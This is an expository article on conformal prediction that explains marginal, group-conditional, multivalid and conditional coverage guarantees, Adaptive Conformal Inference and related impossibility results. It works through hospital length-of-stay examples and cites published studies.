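# Group-conditional and multivalid coverage in online conformal prediction

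## What does a coverage guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a set of plausible answers, sized so that a chosen share of the sets contain the true answer. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop it in the late 1990s. It works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs. Better models produce smaller sets, but the sets reach the chosen share whether the model is good or bad. Online conformal prediction handles cases that arrive one at a time, under conditions that may change from one case to the next.

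The promised share is an average, so it can be correct even when the sets miss most of the cases in some group. It therefore matters what the average is taken over.

A hospital wants to forecast how many days each new patient will stay. A model takes the patient's record x and outputs a number f(x), say 6 days. To turn that number into a prediction set, the hospital needs a threshold q and a conformal score s(x, y), which measures how badly an answer y fits the model's output for x. The simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most q, so with f(x) = 6 and q = 3, it contains every stay from 3 to 9 days. The set covers the case if the patient goes home on day 8 and misses it if she goes home on day 12. The target coverage is 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means that 90% of cases should be covered.

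Other scores give sets of other shapes. Dividing the error by an estimate of the noise makes the sets wider for unpredictable patients and narrower for routine ones. The coverage guarantee holds for any of these scores, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls the choice of score the most important practical decision, since a poor one leads to sets too large to be useful.

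### Split conformal prediction

Once the score is fixed, only q is left to pick, and split conformal prediction picks it from past errors. The hospital fits its model on one batch of past patients and holds out a second batch, the calibration set. Errors on the first batch would be misleadingly small because the model was fitted to those patients. Suppose the calibration set has n = 9 patients and the hospital wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2.

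1. Compute the nine scores and sort them: 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 1.8, 2.3, 2.9, 3.6, 7.2.
2. Compute the rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8.
3. Take the 8th smallest score as the threshold: q = 3.6.
4. For a new patient with f(x) = 6, output every y with |y − 6| ≤ 3.6, which is 2.4 to 9.6 days.

The n + 1 counts the new patient along with the nine already scored. The guarantee assumes only that the ten patients are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to turn up in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed list. If no scores tie, the new patient's score is then equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It is at most 3.6 exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, and the chance of that is 8 in 10. This holds however good or bad the model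 is. In general, the chance of coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Nine patients are too few to support a 95% guarantee. If the hospital had asked for one, the rank would have been ⌈0.95 × 10⌉ = 10, but the list has only nine entries. The rule would then have set q to infinity, and the set would have contained every possible stay.

This is marginal coverage, which means coverage on average over all cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Risk Control* that the probability is over the draw of the calibration cases and the new case jointly. But a hospital draws one calibration list and keeps using it. If the cases are independent and no scores are tied, the true coverage from that list follows a Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)) distribution. With nine calibration patients and α = 0.2, this has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.12,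 and about one list in five gives true coverage below 70%. With 999 patients, the standard deviation falls to about 0.013. So the guarantee holds at any sample size, but when the calibration set is small, the coverage a particular hospital gets can be well below the target.

### Adaptive Conformal Inference

Exchangeability fails easily. During the 2020 US presidential election, *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict county vote totals as results came in. Eastern counties report before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones, so the order isn't random. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) rebuilt the core of that method on about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone and shuffled within each zone. The standard method's coverage temporarily fell far below its 90% target whenever the count crossed into a new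 time zone.

Their remedy was to drop the assumption altogether and work in rounds. In round t:

1. The case x(t) arrives.
2. The system outputs the set of all y with s(x(t), y) ≤ q(t).
3. The true answer y(t) arrives, and the system records e(t) = 1 for a miss and e(t) = 0 otherwise.
4. The system sets the next threshold, q(t+1).

The sequence of cases can be anything, including one that an adversary picks to make the method fail. The cases may not follow any probability distribution, so no method can promise a 90% chance of coverage in a given round. A method can still promise long-run coverage, the share of rounds covered over the whole run.

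Adaptive Conformal Inference (ACI) gets there with one line:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α)

Here η is a positive step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 days, a miss raises the threshold by 0.45 days and a covered case lowers it by 0.05. Nine covered cases undo one miss, so the threshold holds its level only if misses run at one in ten. (Gibbs and Candès originally adjusted the nominal miss level, which then picked a quantile of past scores. The version that moves the threshold directly is simpler, and recent work uses the name ACI for it too.)

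The proof that this works takes a few lines. Write the update out for rounds 1 to T and add everything up. Each intermediate threshold appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

q(T+1) − q(1) = η × [(e(1) − α) + … + (e(T) − α)].

Dividing by ηT gives

(share of misses) − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (ηT).

The miss rate can therefore stay away from α only if the threshold runs off towards infinity. If all scores lie between 0 and some number B, it can't. Once q(t) is above B, the set contains every answer, a miss is impossible, and the threshold comes back down. Once q(t) is below 0, the set is empty, a miss is certain, and the threshold goes back up. It overshoots either end by at most one step. Starting anywhere between 0 and B, then,

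|share of misses − α| ≤ (B + η) / (ηT).

This holds with certainty on every sequence, even if the hospital retrains its model after each patient. If errors never exceed 30 days and η = 0.5, the bound is 61/T, which is about 6 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 0.6 after 10,000. In practice, the gap tends to be smaller than the bound. On the election data, the corresponding bound for the original version is 6 points over 3,000 counties, but Gibbs and Candès found that coverage stayed close to 90% throughout the night and fluctuated no more than independent coin flips with a 90% success rate would.

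ACI is also an instance of an older method, online gradient descent, applied to the pinball loss. For a threshold q and a score s, this loss is (1 − α)(s − q) if the score is above the threshold and α(q − s) if it is below. The loss per day is larger for misses than for over-wide sets, and the fixed threshold with the smallest average loss is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. The slope of the loss in q is −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a covered case, which can be written as α − e(t). A step of size η down this slope is the ACI update.

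Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, showed that the telescoping trick works for gradient descent with a constant step on any loss, provided the iterates grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The average slope then goes to zero, which for the pinball loss means correct long-run coverage. They also showed that a zero average slope is different from a low loss. For example, if the target is 50% coverage and every score equals 5, a threshold that alternates between 0 and 10 covers half the rounds but is always 5 away from the score.

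That example is artificial, but real runs have a milder form of the problem. The bound above gets tighter as η grows. With η = 5, the hospital's bound drops to 7/T, but every miss widens the next patient's interval by nine days. With a constant step, the threshold never settles, even on independent, identically distributed data. Angelopoulos and colleagues state in their textbook that the chance of covering the next case then comes arbitrarily close to 0, and arbitrarily close to 1, infinitely often. Steps that shrink over time fix this, but the long-run guarantee then tightens more slowly.

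In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) considered algorithms whose miss rate stays within a constant times T^(−β) of α on every sequence. Constant-step ACI has β = 1. They proved that for β up to 1/2, an algorithm can meet this requirement and still match split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data turn out to be independent and identically distributed. Its round-by-round coverage errors then add up to the order of √T over T rounds. For β above 1/2, these errors must add up to at least the order of T^β. Even an ideal method with exactly 90% coverage in each round has a miss count that randomly drifts from the expected number by about √T. A method that must keep the count closer than that has to correct for luck by deliberately making some sets too wide or too narrow.

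A long-run guarantee constrains coverage over the whole sequence, but coverage over shorter periods can still vary considerably. Gibbs and Candès found this when forecasting stock market volatility. When their score divided each error by the predicted volatility, ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, where a fixed method failed. They plotted four of twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed method failed visibly on them, and reported that ACI did well on all twelve. When the score was the undivided error, two-year coverage swung far from the target, even though the long-run guarantee was the same.

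### Losses other than a miss

A miss is a yes-or-no error, and some tasks need a graded one. If a model marks the pixels of an image that show a tumour, the natural error is the fraction of tumour pixels it leaves out. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues) keeps the expected value of such a loss at or below α, provided the loss is bounded and never increases as the set grows. On images of gut polyps, with a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the average fraction of polyp pixels missed was 9.87%. If the loss can increase as the set grows, the expected loss of this calibration-set method can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition and requires the algorithm to be stable instead. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extends risk control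 to arbitrary sequences by replacing e(t) − α with the loss minus its target.

### Marginal, group-conditional and conditional coverage

The discussion so far concerns coverage over all cases pooled together. Stronger guarantees require the same coverage level within smaller groups of cases. C(X) denotes the prediction set for a random case X with true answer Y.

| Coverage | Requirement | For the hospital, at 90% |
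|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Y is in C(X) with probability at least 1 − α | Nine in ten of all patients |
| Group-conditional | The same, given that X belongs to G, for each listed group G | Nine in ten emergency patients, and nine in ten patients over 80 |
| Conditional | The same, given X = x, for every single value x | Nine in ten patients with any one exact record |

A group is a set of cases defined by a rule that the hospital can check before it knows the outcome. Groups may overlap, as emergency patients and patients over 80 do. On an arbitrary sequence, coverage is measured as a share of rounds instead of a probability. Long-run coverage is the counterpart of marginal coverage, and its group version counts only the rounds that belong to the group. Multivalid coverage is stricter because it also separates the rounds by threshold. Conditional coverage has no counterpart when every record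 is unique, because each record then has only one round, which is either a hit or a miss. Even with well-behaved random data, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for continuous inputs and still give informative sets unless it makes further assumptions.

One piece of arithmetic ties the marginal and group levels together. Split all cases into groups that don't overlap. Then

overall coverage = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × (coverage within the group).

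If every group has 90% coverage over a run of rounds, overall coverage is also 90%, whatever the case mix (the share of rounds that falls in each group). This follows from counting and needs no assumptions. But 90% coverage overall doesn't imply 90% in every group. Suppose 80% of the hospital's patients come for planned surgery and the sets cover 95% of them, while the other 20% are emergencies and the sets cover 70%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which is the target. ACI's update depends only on e(t), not on the patient's group, so with these numbers its upward and downward steps cancel and coverage for emergency patients stays at 70%.

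## How can a long-run target be met while hard cases fail?

Suppose the hospital makes 1,000 forecasts with a target coverage of 90%. The length of stay is easy to predict for 900 of the patients and hard to predict for the other 100, who have several serious illnesses at once.

| Patients | Cases | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Hard | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

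The total is exactly on target, but the split could be even worse. A 90% target allows 100 misses in 1,000 cases, and a marginal guarantee doesn't restrict where they fall, so all 100 hard patients could be misses. In general, if a group makes up a share π of the cases and the overall miss rate is α, the group's own miss rate can be as high as α/π, up to a limit of 100%. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, note that a method can miss every case from a minority group that appears with frequency α and still have correct marginal coverage. The maximum miss rate is lower for larger groups. With α = 0.1, coverage can't fall below 50% for a group with a fifth of the cases, or below 80% for a group with half of them.

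A table like this can come about in several ways. A shared threshold may suit the easy patients and not the hard ones. A method may reach its target with sets that carry no information. Or it may make up for early misses by widening later sets. (The total would also rise, with no better forecasts for anyone, if the hospital sent some hard patients elsewhere.)

### One threshold for different groups

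Suppose the errors for hard patients are spread evenly from 0 to 20 days, while 880 of the 900 easy patients have errors of at most 4 days. Then exactly 900 of the 1,000 errors are 4 days or less, and a threshold of q = 4 gives 90% coverage overall. But only a fifth of the hard patients have errors that small. They would need a threshold of 18 days to get 90% coverage. Collecting more calibration data wouldn't help them, because it would only estimate the overall threshold more precisely.

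A group's coverage under a shared threshold is the share of its scores at or below that threshold. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that this coverage falls short of the target exactly when the group's own (1 − α) score quantile is above the shared threshold.

They also measured the effect in forecasts for people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. From one visit, a model predicted brain and cognitive measurements one, two and four years later, and a later visit counted as covered only if every audited measurement fell within its interval. Overall coverage was on target. These are some of the group figures from a cohort of 400 people, with one shared threshold and a 90% target:

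| Group (groups overlap) | Visits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1% |
| Men | 277 | 90.6% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% |
| Most severe dementia at the first visit | 40 | 82.5% |

In the last row, 33 of 40 visits were covered. If the true coverage were 90% and the visits were independent, a result that low or lower would occur about one time in ten, so this figure is weak evidence by itself. The pattern across groups is better evidence. Among 90 larger groups, from two cohorts and two forecasting models, coverage fell as the group's own threshold rose relative to the shared one, with a correlation of −0.83.

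The size of the gap varies a lot between applications. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports a mild case, with coverage between 86.7% and 92.3% across twelve groups defined by race and education. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a study of dosing models for the blood thinner warfarin, reports a severe one. Its conformal intervals had overall coverage of at least 89.8%, against a target of 90%. Yet coverage was below the target for every ancestry label that plausibly captured Black patients, and 20 to 30 points below it for the smallest of these labels, though estimates for small labels are noisy. The model predicted doses about as accurately for Black patients as for everyone else, so equal average accuracy doesn't imply equal coverage, which depends on how often a group has very large errors.

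Updating the threshold online doesn't remove the problem. Suppose every tenth patient is hard, with an error of 25 days, and the other nine have errors of 1 day. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.25, ACI raises the threshold by 0.225 days after a miss and lowers it by 0.025 after a covered case. Starting from 1.2, the threshold drops to 0.975 over nine easy patients, all covered. ACI then misses the hard patient, and the threshold returns to 1.2. This cycle can repeat forever, with exactly 90% coverage overall and 0% for hard patients.

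Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, produced a less extreme example with forecasts of stock volatility. They defined 20 overlapping groups of trading days, such as every second day and every third day, and added noise to each day's returns for every group the day belonged to. ACI came very close to 90% coverage over all days but undercovered most of the other groups, some by 10 to 20 percentage points. Days in few groups had less noise, and their extra coverage offset the shortfall. Because the noise was artificial, the experiment shows that ACI can fail this way but doesn't measure how often it does in real markets.

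### The all-or-nothing rule

Coverage can also be correct when the sets are useless. Bastani and colleagues describe a rule that uses neither the model nor the data. It outputs every possible answer on a share 1 − α of the rounds and the empty set on the rest. For a 90% target, it repeats a cycle of nine full sets and one empty set. After T rounds, the number of misses is within one of T/10, so coverage is within 1/T of the target on any sequence. This is a better guarantee than the ACI bound of 61/T in the earlier hospital example.

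If the hard patients arrive on the empty rounds, their coverage is zero. But if a random draw decides which rounds get the empty set, every group, including the hard patients, ends up with about 90% coverage, so group-conditional coverage isn't enough to exclude the rule. Measuring coverage at each threshold reveals the problem, because coverage is 100% among the full sets and 0% among the empty ones. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) explain in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* that requiring the right coverage at each threshold stops a method from mixing thresholds with very different coverage rates. Multivalid algorithms enforce this requirement within each group.

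Ordinary methods can turn into this rule unintentionally. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) point out in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* that ACI does so when its step size is large. Suppose errors are always above 0 and never above 30 days, η = 1,000, and the threshold starts at 0. The first patient is a miss, and the threshold jumps to 900. It then falls by 100 per patient, so the next nine patients all get sets that contain every possible stay. When the threshold is back at 0, the next patient is a miss and the cycle repeats. The coverage bound, (B + η)/(ηT), is 1.03/T, which is almost as small as it can get. Choosing the step size to make this bound small therefore leads to uninformative sets.

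In 2022, Bastani and colleagues found similar behaviour with a small step size. They fed ACI a synthetic sequence of scores that rose from 0 to 0.5 in 5,283 equal increments, matching the length of their stock data. A threshold of q gave an interval of width 2q, and the largest possible score was 1, so no interval could be wider than 2. ACI's intervals had an average width of 1.839, compared with 0.526 for their multivalid method. Intervals just wide enough to reach each score would have averaged 0.5.

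The version of ACI in that experiment chose its threshold from the last 100 scores. On a rising sequence, each new score is larger than all of those, so the method covers a case only when it outputs the full set. To reach 90% coverage, it must output the full set on about 90% of rounds, which gives an expected average width of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85, very close to the measured value. The newer version, which moves the threshold directly, would easily keep up, because with a step of 0.005 a miss raises the threshold by 0.0045, while the scores rise by less than 0.0001 per round. The experiment is better read as a demonstration that correct long-run coverage permits this behaviour than as a verdict on current forms of ACI.

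Infinite sets still appear in more recent tests. DtACI is a variant that runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. Liu and colleagues ran it on daily opening prices of American Express shares from 2008 to 2018, with a 95% target. It covered 95.6% of days, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinite. Their own method, which has no step size to tune, produced no infinite intervals but covered only 93.2%. The median widths were similar, 12.6 for DtACI and 11.5 for theirs, so someone who checked only coverage and median width would have preferred DtACI.

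### Wide sets that offset earlier misses

The order in which patients arrive can also produce the 1,000-case table. In this example, the 100 hard patients come first, and ACI is run again with α = 0.1 and η = 0.25, starting from a threshold of 1 day.

1. The first 80 hard patients have errors of 25 days. All are misses, and the threshold climbs from 1 to 19 days.
2. The next 20 hard patients have errors of 15 days. The sets cover all of them, and the threshold falls to 18.5.
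3. The 900 easy patients have errors of 1 day. The sets cover the first 701 in a row while the threshold drifts down to 0.975.
4. Among the remaining 199 easy patients, one in ten is a miss, which makes 20 in total. The threshold ends where it began, at 1 day.

ACI has covered 20 hard patients and 880 easy ones. The first easy patient's interval extended 18.5 days either side of a forecast that was off by 1 day. That interval adds a covered case to the count but doesn't help the 80 patients whose stays the hospital got wrong.

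A method that guarantees long-run coverage on every sequence must do some of this offsetting. Gui and colleagues studied a requirement that limits excess misses after T rounds to a constant times T^(1−β), and the amount of offsetting depends on β. They measured the harm from offsetting on independent, identically distributed data, where there is no shift to correct for.

The benchmark is an oracle that knows the data distribution and covers the next case with probability exactly 1 − α, whatever has happened so far. A disagreement is a round in which the true answer lies in exactly one of the algorithm's and the oracle's prediction sets. The worst-case expected number of disagreements grows like T^max(1/2, β), even for the best possible algorithm.

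The exponent 1/2 comes from learning the distribution. A threshold estimated from t past scores has a coverage error of about 1/√t, and these errors add up to about √T over T rounds. No algorithm can improve on that order, even without a long-run requirement.

The requirement's effect depends on β because the oracle's miss count drifts randomly, with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T). For α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, that is 30 misses. If the constant in the requirement is 1, β = 0.3 allows an excess of 631 misses, which the oracle would almost never reach. With β = 0.7 the limit is 16, which the oracle would often exceed, so an algorithm that has to respect the limit must depart from the oracle. The effect changes at β = 1/2 because the limit and the random drift both grow like √T there.

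The rate T^β follows from dividing the run into blocks. In a block of n rounds, the oracle's excess typically moves by about √n, while the algorithm's can move by only about T^(1−β). If the blocks are long enough for the oracle's excess to move about twice as far as the algorithm's can, n is of order T^(2−2β), and the algorithm must disagree with the oracle about T^(1−β) times in each block. There are T/n blocks, which is of order T^(2β−1), so the disagreements total about T^β.

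Gui and colleagues also found a method that achieves the best rate. It runs split conformal prediction and tracks the excess. If one more miss would break the upper limit, it outputs every possible answer. If one more covered case would break the lower limit, it outputs the empty set. On all other rounds it outputs the split conformal set. When the data are independent and β is below 1/2, the expected number of times such a rule intervenes on an exactly calibrated method stays bounded, however long the run. Above 1/2 the rule keeps intervening, and a patient who arrives on one of these rounds gets a full or an empty set, however easy the case is.

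ACI does worse than this. To satisfy the same requirement for β between 0 and 1, it can use step sizes proportional to t^(−(1−β)). Its threshold then fluctuates around the correct value by about the square root of the step size. Adding up these fluctuations gives a number of disagreements of order T^((1+β)/2), provided the density of the scores has positive upper and lower bounds. For T = 10,000, and with every constant set to 1, the rates compare as follows:

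| β | Excess misses allowed | Best possible disagreement | ACI's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |

The constants matter in practice, so these are orders of magnitude rather than forecasts. In simulations of 250,000 rounds, ACI's disagreements grew faster than the other method's for all three values of β, even though ACI started at the correct threshold.

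The oracle in these results is calibrated for the next case on average, ignoring which group it belongs to. In the example with a shared threshold of 4 days, if patients arrive as independent draws from that population, always using 4 days is an exact oracle because a new patient has a 90% chance of coverage. An algorithm could match this oracle on every round, with no offsetting, and hard patients would still have 20% coverage.

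## Why can coverage not be guaranteed for every individual case?

The obvious way to protect hard patients is to demand conditional coverage, which means 90% for every exact patient record. If the record includes age in days and blood values to several decimal places, practically no two patients share one. In full, the requirement is

P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every record x and every distribution of the data.

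The probability is over the calibration cases and the new patient's outcome. Requiring the guarantee to hold for every distribution makes it distribution-free, like that of split conformal prediction, but also makes it unattainable.

### A patient that the sample would never show

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a method with distribution-free conditional coverage must produce sets of infinite expected length. This happens at almost every x that has zero probability by itself, as any exact value of a continuous measurement does. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a sharper version. If no single input value has positive probability, then for every record x and every conceivable answer y,

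P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

With a 90% target, the prediction set for a healthy 30-year-old with a broken wrist must include a hospital stay of 300 days at least 90% of the time, and the same is true of 3,000 days. The proof compares the real population of patients, P, with one that is almost indistinguishable from it.

1. Pick the record x of the patient with the broken wrist and the answer y = 300 days.
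2. Build a second population, P′. With probability 1 − ε, a patient in P′ is an ordinary draw from P. With probability ε, the patient has exactly the record x and stays exactly 300 days.
3. P itself practically never produces the exact record x, so in P′ everyone with that record stays 300 days. The method promises conditional coverage for every distribution, including P′. When its calibration patients come from P′, C(x) must therefore contain 300 days with probability at least 0.9.
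4. Suppose there are n = 1,000 calibration patients and ε is one in a million. The chance that any of them is a planted patient is at most nε = 0.001. Without one, the sample is just an ordinary sample from P. So when the calibration patients come from P, C(x) must still contain 300 days with probability at least 0.9 − 0.001.
5. The argument works for any positive ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the bound becomes 0.9.

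Infinite length follows because each possible answer is missing from C(x) with probability at most α. On average, then, C(x) leaves out at most α(a + b) of the range from 0 to a + b. Whenever its length is at most a, it leaves out at least b of that range, so this happens with probability at most α(a + b)/b, which approaches α as b grows. This holds for every a, so C(x) is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α.

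The theorem applies to every P without point masses, however smooth, so no method that meets the requirement can give narrow sets when the data are well behaved and wide ones only when they aren't. The all-or-nothing rule, which chooses at random which patients get the empty set, meets the requirement exactly. Vovk used it to show that his bound can't be improved.

Limiting outcomes to a bounded range doesn't help much either. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) treats a prediction set as the answers that a statistical test fails to reject. A miss is then a false rejection of the true answer, and a small set requires a test that often rejects wrong answers. Suppose someone proposes an answer for record x uniformly at random from the whole range. The outcomes at x could also be uniformly random, and the calibration sample almost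 surely contains no patient with record x to provide evidence against this. A valid test must therefore reject the proposed answer with probability at most α, by a result that Kraft published in 1955 and attributed to Le Cam. This means the expected size of the set is at least 1 − α of the whole range. If no stay can exceed 30 days and α = 0.1, the expected size is at least 27 days.

Summing the inequality above over all answers y gives the same bound, so the testing view doesn't strengthen the impossibility result. It does show that the difficulty is the old one of requiring a test to have power at a point where the data carry no information.

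Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* that the result also holds for discrete inputs, such as real records with finitely many digits, if each individual value is rare compared with 1/n. With ten million equally common records and 1,000 calibration patients, their bound implies that, for every record, the set is infinitely long with probability at least 88%, compared with 90% in the continuous case. They also proved a version for whole environments, such as a new hospital that joins a network, which applies to methods whose sets have the same size throughout each environment.

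If the record contains only the ward and an age band, each combination appears many times in the calibration data, so a separate threshold for each combination gives conditional coverage. This approach depends on the sample containing repeated cases.

### What smoothness assumptions buy

The population P′ is strange because a patient with a record almost identical to x would go home the next day. A hospital could reasonably assume that outcomes change gradually between similar records. This assumption excludes P′, so the proof no longer works, and patients with records near x then provide information about outcomes at x.

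*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), a preprint by Lei and Wasserman, constructs prediction bands that have marginal coverage at any sample size, with no assumptions about the distribution. Under regularity conditions on the density, their coverage at individual values of x also approaches the target as the sample grows. Methods of this kind estimate the spread of outcomes in a neighbourhood of x and shrink the neighbourhood as more data arrive. Because the result for individual values of x holds only in the limit, a hospital with 1,000 patients cannot use it to determine how close its coverage at a given x is to the target.

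Coverage can be guaranteed for every individual case under a stronger assumption. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook least-squares prediction interval has coverage of exactly 1 − α at every x, even in small samples, if outcomes follow a linear function of the record plus normally distributed noise with the same variance for everyone. But the hospital in the earlier example would violate this model, because errors are spread over a much wider range for its hard patients than for its easy ones.

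The calibration data also can't confirm the smoothness assumption, because a sample from a smooth population and a sample from one with a planted patient are almost always identical. The hospital has to justify the assumption from medical knowledge. An arbitrary online sequence has no distribution to which the assumption could apply.

*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024), a later paper by Vovk, reports that conditional coverage is possible asymptotically in a very strong sense, while the finite-sample results are "mathematically less satisfying but may hold great promise in practice".

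### Coverage for every group above a minimum size

Perhaps individual records are too much to ask for. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, started from a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as older patients made up the difference. To exclude this, the doctor doesn't need a guarantee for each record. It would be enough to have one for every group of reasonable size:

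The probability that C(X) contains Y, given that X is in G, is at least 1 − α for every distribution and every group G with a share of at least δ.

Approximate conditional coverage requires coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. With δ = 1, this is marginal coverage, and as δ goes to zero, it becomes conditional coverage. In a population of patients, for example, setting α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 requires at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, including groups that nobody specified in advance.

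A simple way to achieve this is to lower the overall miss rate to αδ. A group's miss rate can't exceed the overall miss rate divided by the group's share, so every group with a share of at least δ then has a miss rate of at most α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, αδ is 0.005, so the doctor can run split conformal prediction at 99.5% instead of 95%. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval grows from 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast to 2.81, which makes it 43% wider. For δ = 0.01, the doctor would need a 99.95% interval, which extends 3.48 standard deviations on each side and requires at least 1,999 calibration patients for a finite threshold. The interval would widen more if the errors had heavier tails.

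This solution is crude because it widens the sets for everyone without trying to find the patients who need wider ones. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better. Their comparison includes a family of rules indexed by a number c between 0 and 1. Each rule builds a set with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, outputs it with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and otherwise outputs the empty set. Setting c = 1 gives the crude solution, and c = 0 gives the all-or-nothing rule.

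Let L(1 − t) be the smallest average length that any set with marginal coverage 1 − t could have if its designer knew the true distribution. If no input value has positive probability, then every method that meets the δ-share requirement has an expected length of at least

the minimum over c of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

In the example with normal errors, the minimum is at c = 1. Intervals from any such method must extend at least 2.81 standard deviations either side on average, even though 1.96 would be enough to give every patient 95% coverage if the distribution were known. In general, the bound uses the length of an ideal set, and split conformal prediction may need a longer one. The two lengths become close in large samples when the underlying model and score are good enough.

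The proof explains why such a modest requirement is so hard to meet. The key step, which Angelopoulos and colleagues present as a lemma, is that a method that covers every group of records with share δ must also cover every group of record-and-outcome pairs with share δ. Even a 95% interval that is exactly right at every x fails this condition when δ = 0.05. Its coverage is zero in the 5% of cases where the error was more than 1.96 standard deviations, and the lemma requires at least 95% coverage in that group.

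Suppose we draw a huge list of M patients from P and treat the list as the entire population. No two patients on the list share a record, so we can specify the group with unusual outcomes by listing their records. The method must cover that group because its guarantee holds for every population. A sample from the list looks almost the same as a sample from P, because they differ only when the same patient is drawn twice. For 1,000 calibration patients, one new patient and a list of 100 million, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

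### Restricting the groups

The requirement fails because it includes every possible group, most of which no doctor would care about. Barber and colleagues therefore also considered restricted classes of groups. One is a fixed list, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. Another is the class of all balls, where a ball contains every patient whose record is within some distance of a given record. Balls are useful because they group similar patients, and a patient mostly wants to know how well the forecasts do for similar people.

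A version of split conformal prediction works for any such class of groups. It computes a threshold for each sufficiently large group in the class and gives each patient the largest threshold among the groups that contain her. The coverage guarantee always holds, but the prediction sets may be very wide, depending on how rich the class is.

The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which the class can pick out every subset. Groups of the form "older than a", for any age a, have VC dimension 1. For a single patient, some such group contains her and another doesn't, but for two patients of different ages, no such group contains the younger one and leaves out the older one. Age ranges with both a lower and an upper limit have dimension 2. In a space of d measurements, balls have dimension d + 1, and so do groups on one side of a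 flat boundary.

Barber and colleagues proved a result in each direction:

- If the VC dimension is small compared with δn/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration cases, the thresholds are close to those that the same rule would choose if it knew the true distribution.
- If the dimension is at least 2n + 2, in the sense that the class can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 points, the lower bound from the previous theorem returns in full.

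The second result assumes coverage for all exchangeable data. If the guarantee is only for independent draws, the proof needs a dimension much larger than n². The reasoning is the same as for the huge list. A class that can pick out any subset of the patients can also pick out those with unusual outcomes.

For a hospital with 20 measurements per patient, balls have dimension 21, so a calibration set of 1,000 is far outside the impossible region. With 2,001 or more measurements per patient, the same calibration set would fall inside that region. The positive result is only partly reassuring. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, δn/(log n)² is only about 12, and the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. The theorem also compares the method with an ideal version of the same rule, which still gives each patient the threshold of her worst group. Barber and colleagues left open how to compute that threshold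 efficiently for balls.

### Limiting how uneven the miss rates are

Instead of restricting the groups, one can allow some of them to fall short and limit by how much. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the record, α(x), and require that

(average of α(X)^k)^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as k grows it approaches conditional coverage. Larger values of k give more weight to high miss rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the miss rates were 2.2% for the easy nine-tenths and 80% for the hard tenth. With k = 2, the result is √(0.9 × 0.022² + 0.1 × 0.8²), or about 25%, well above the 10% target.

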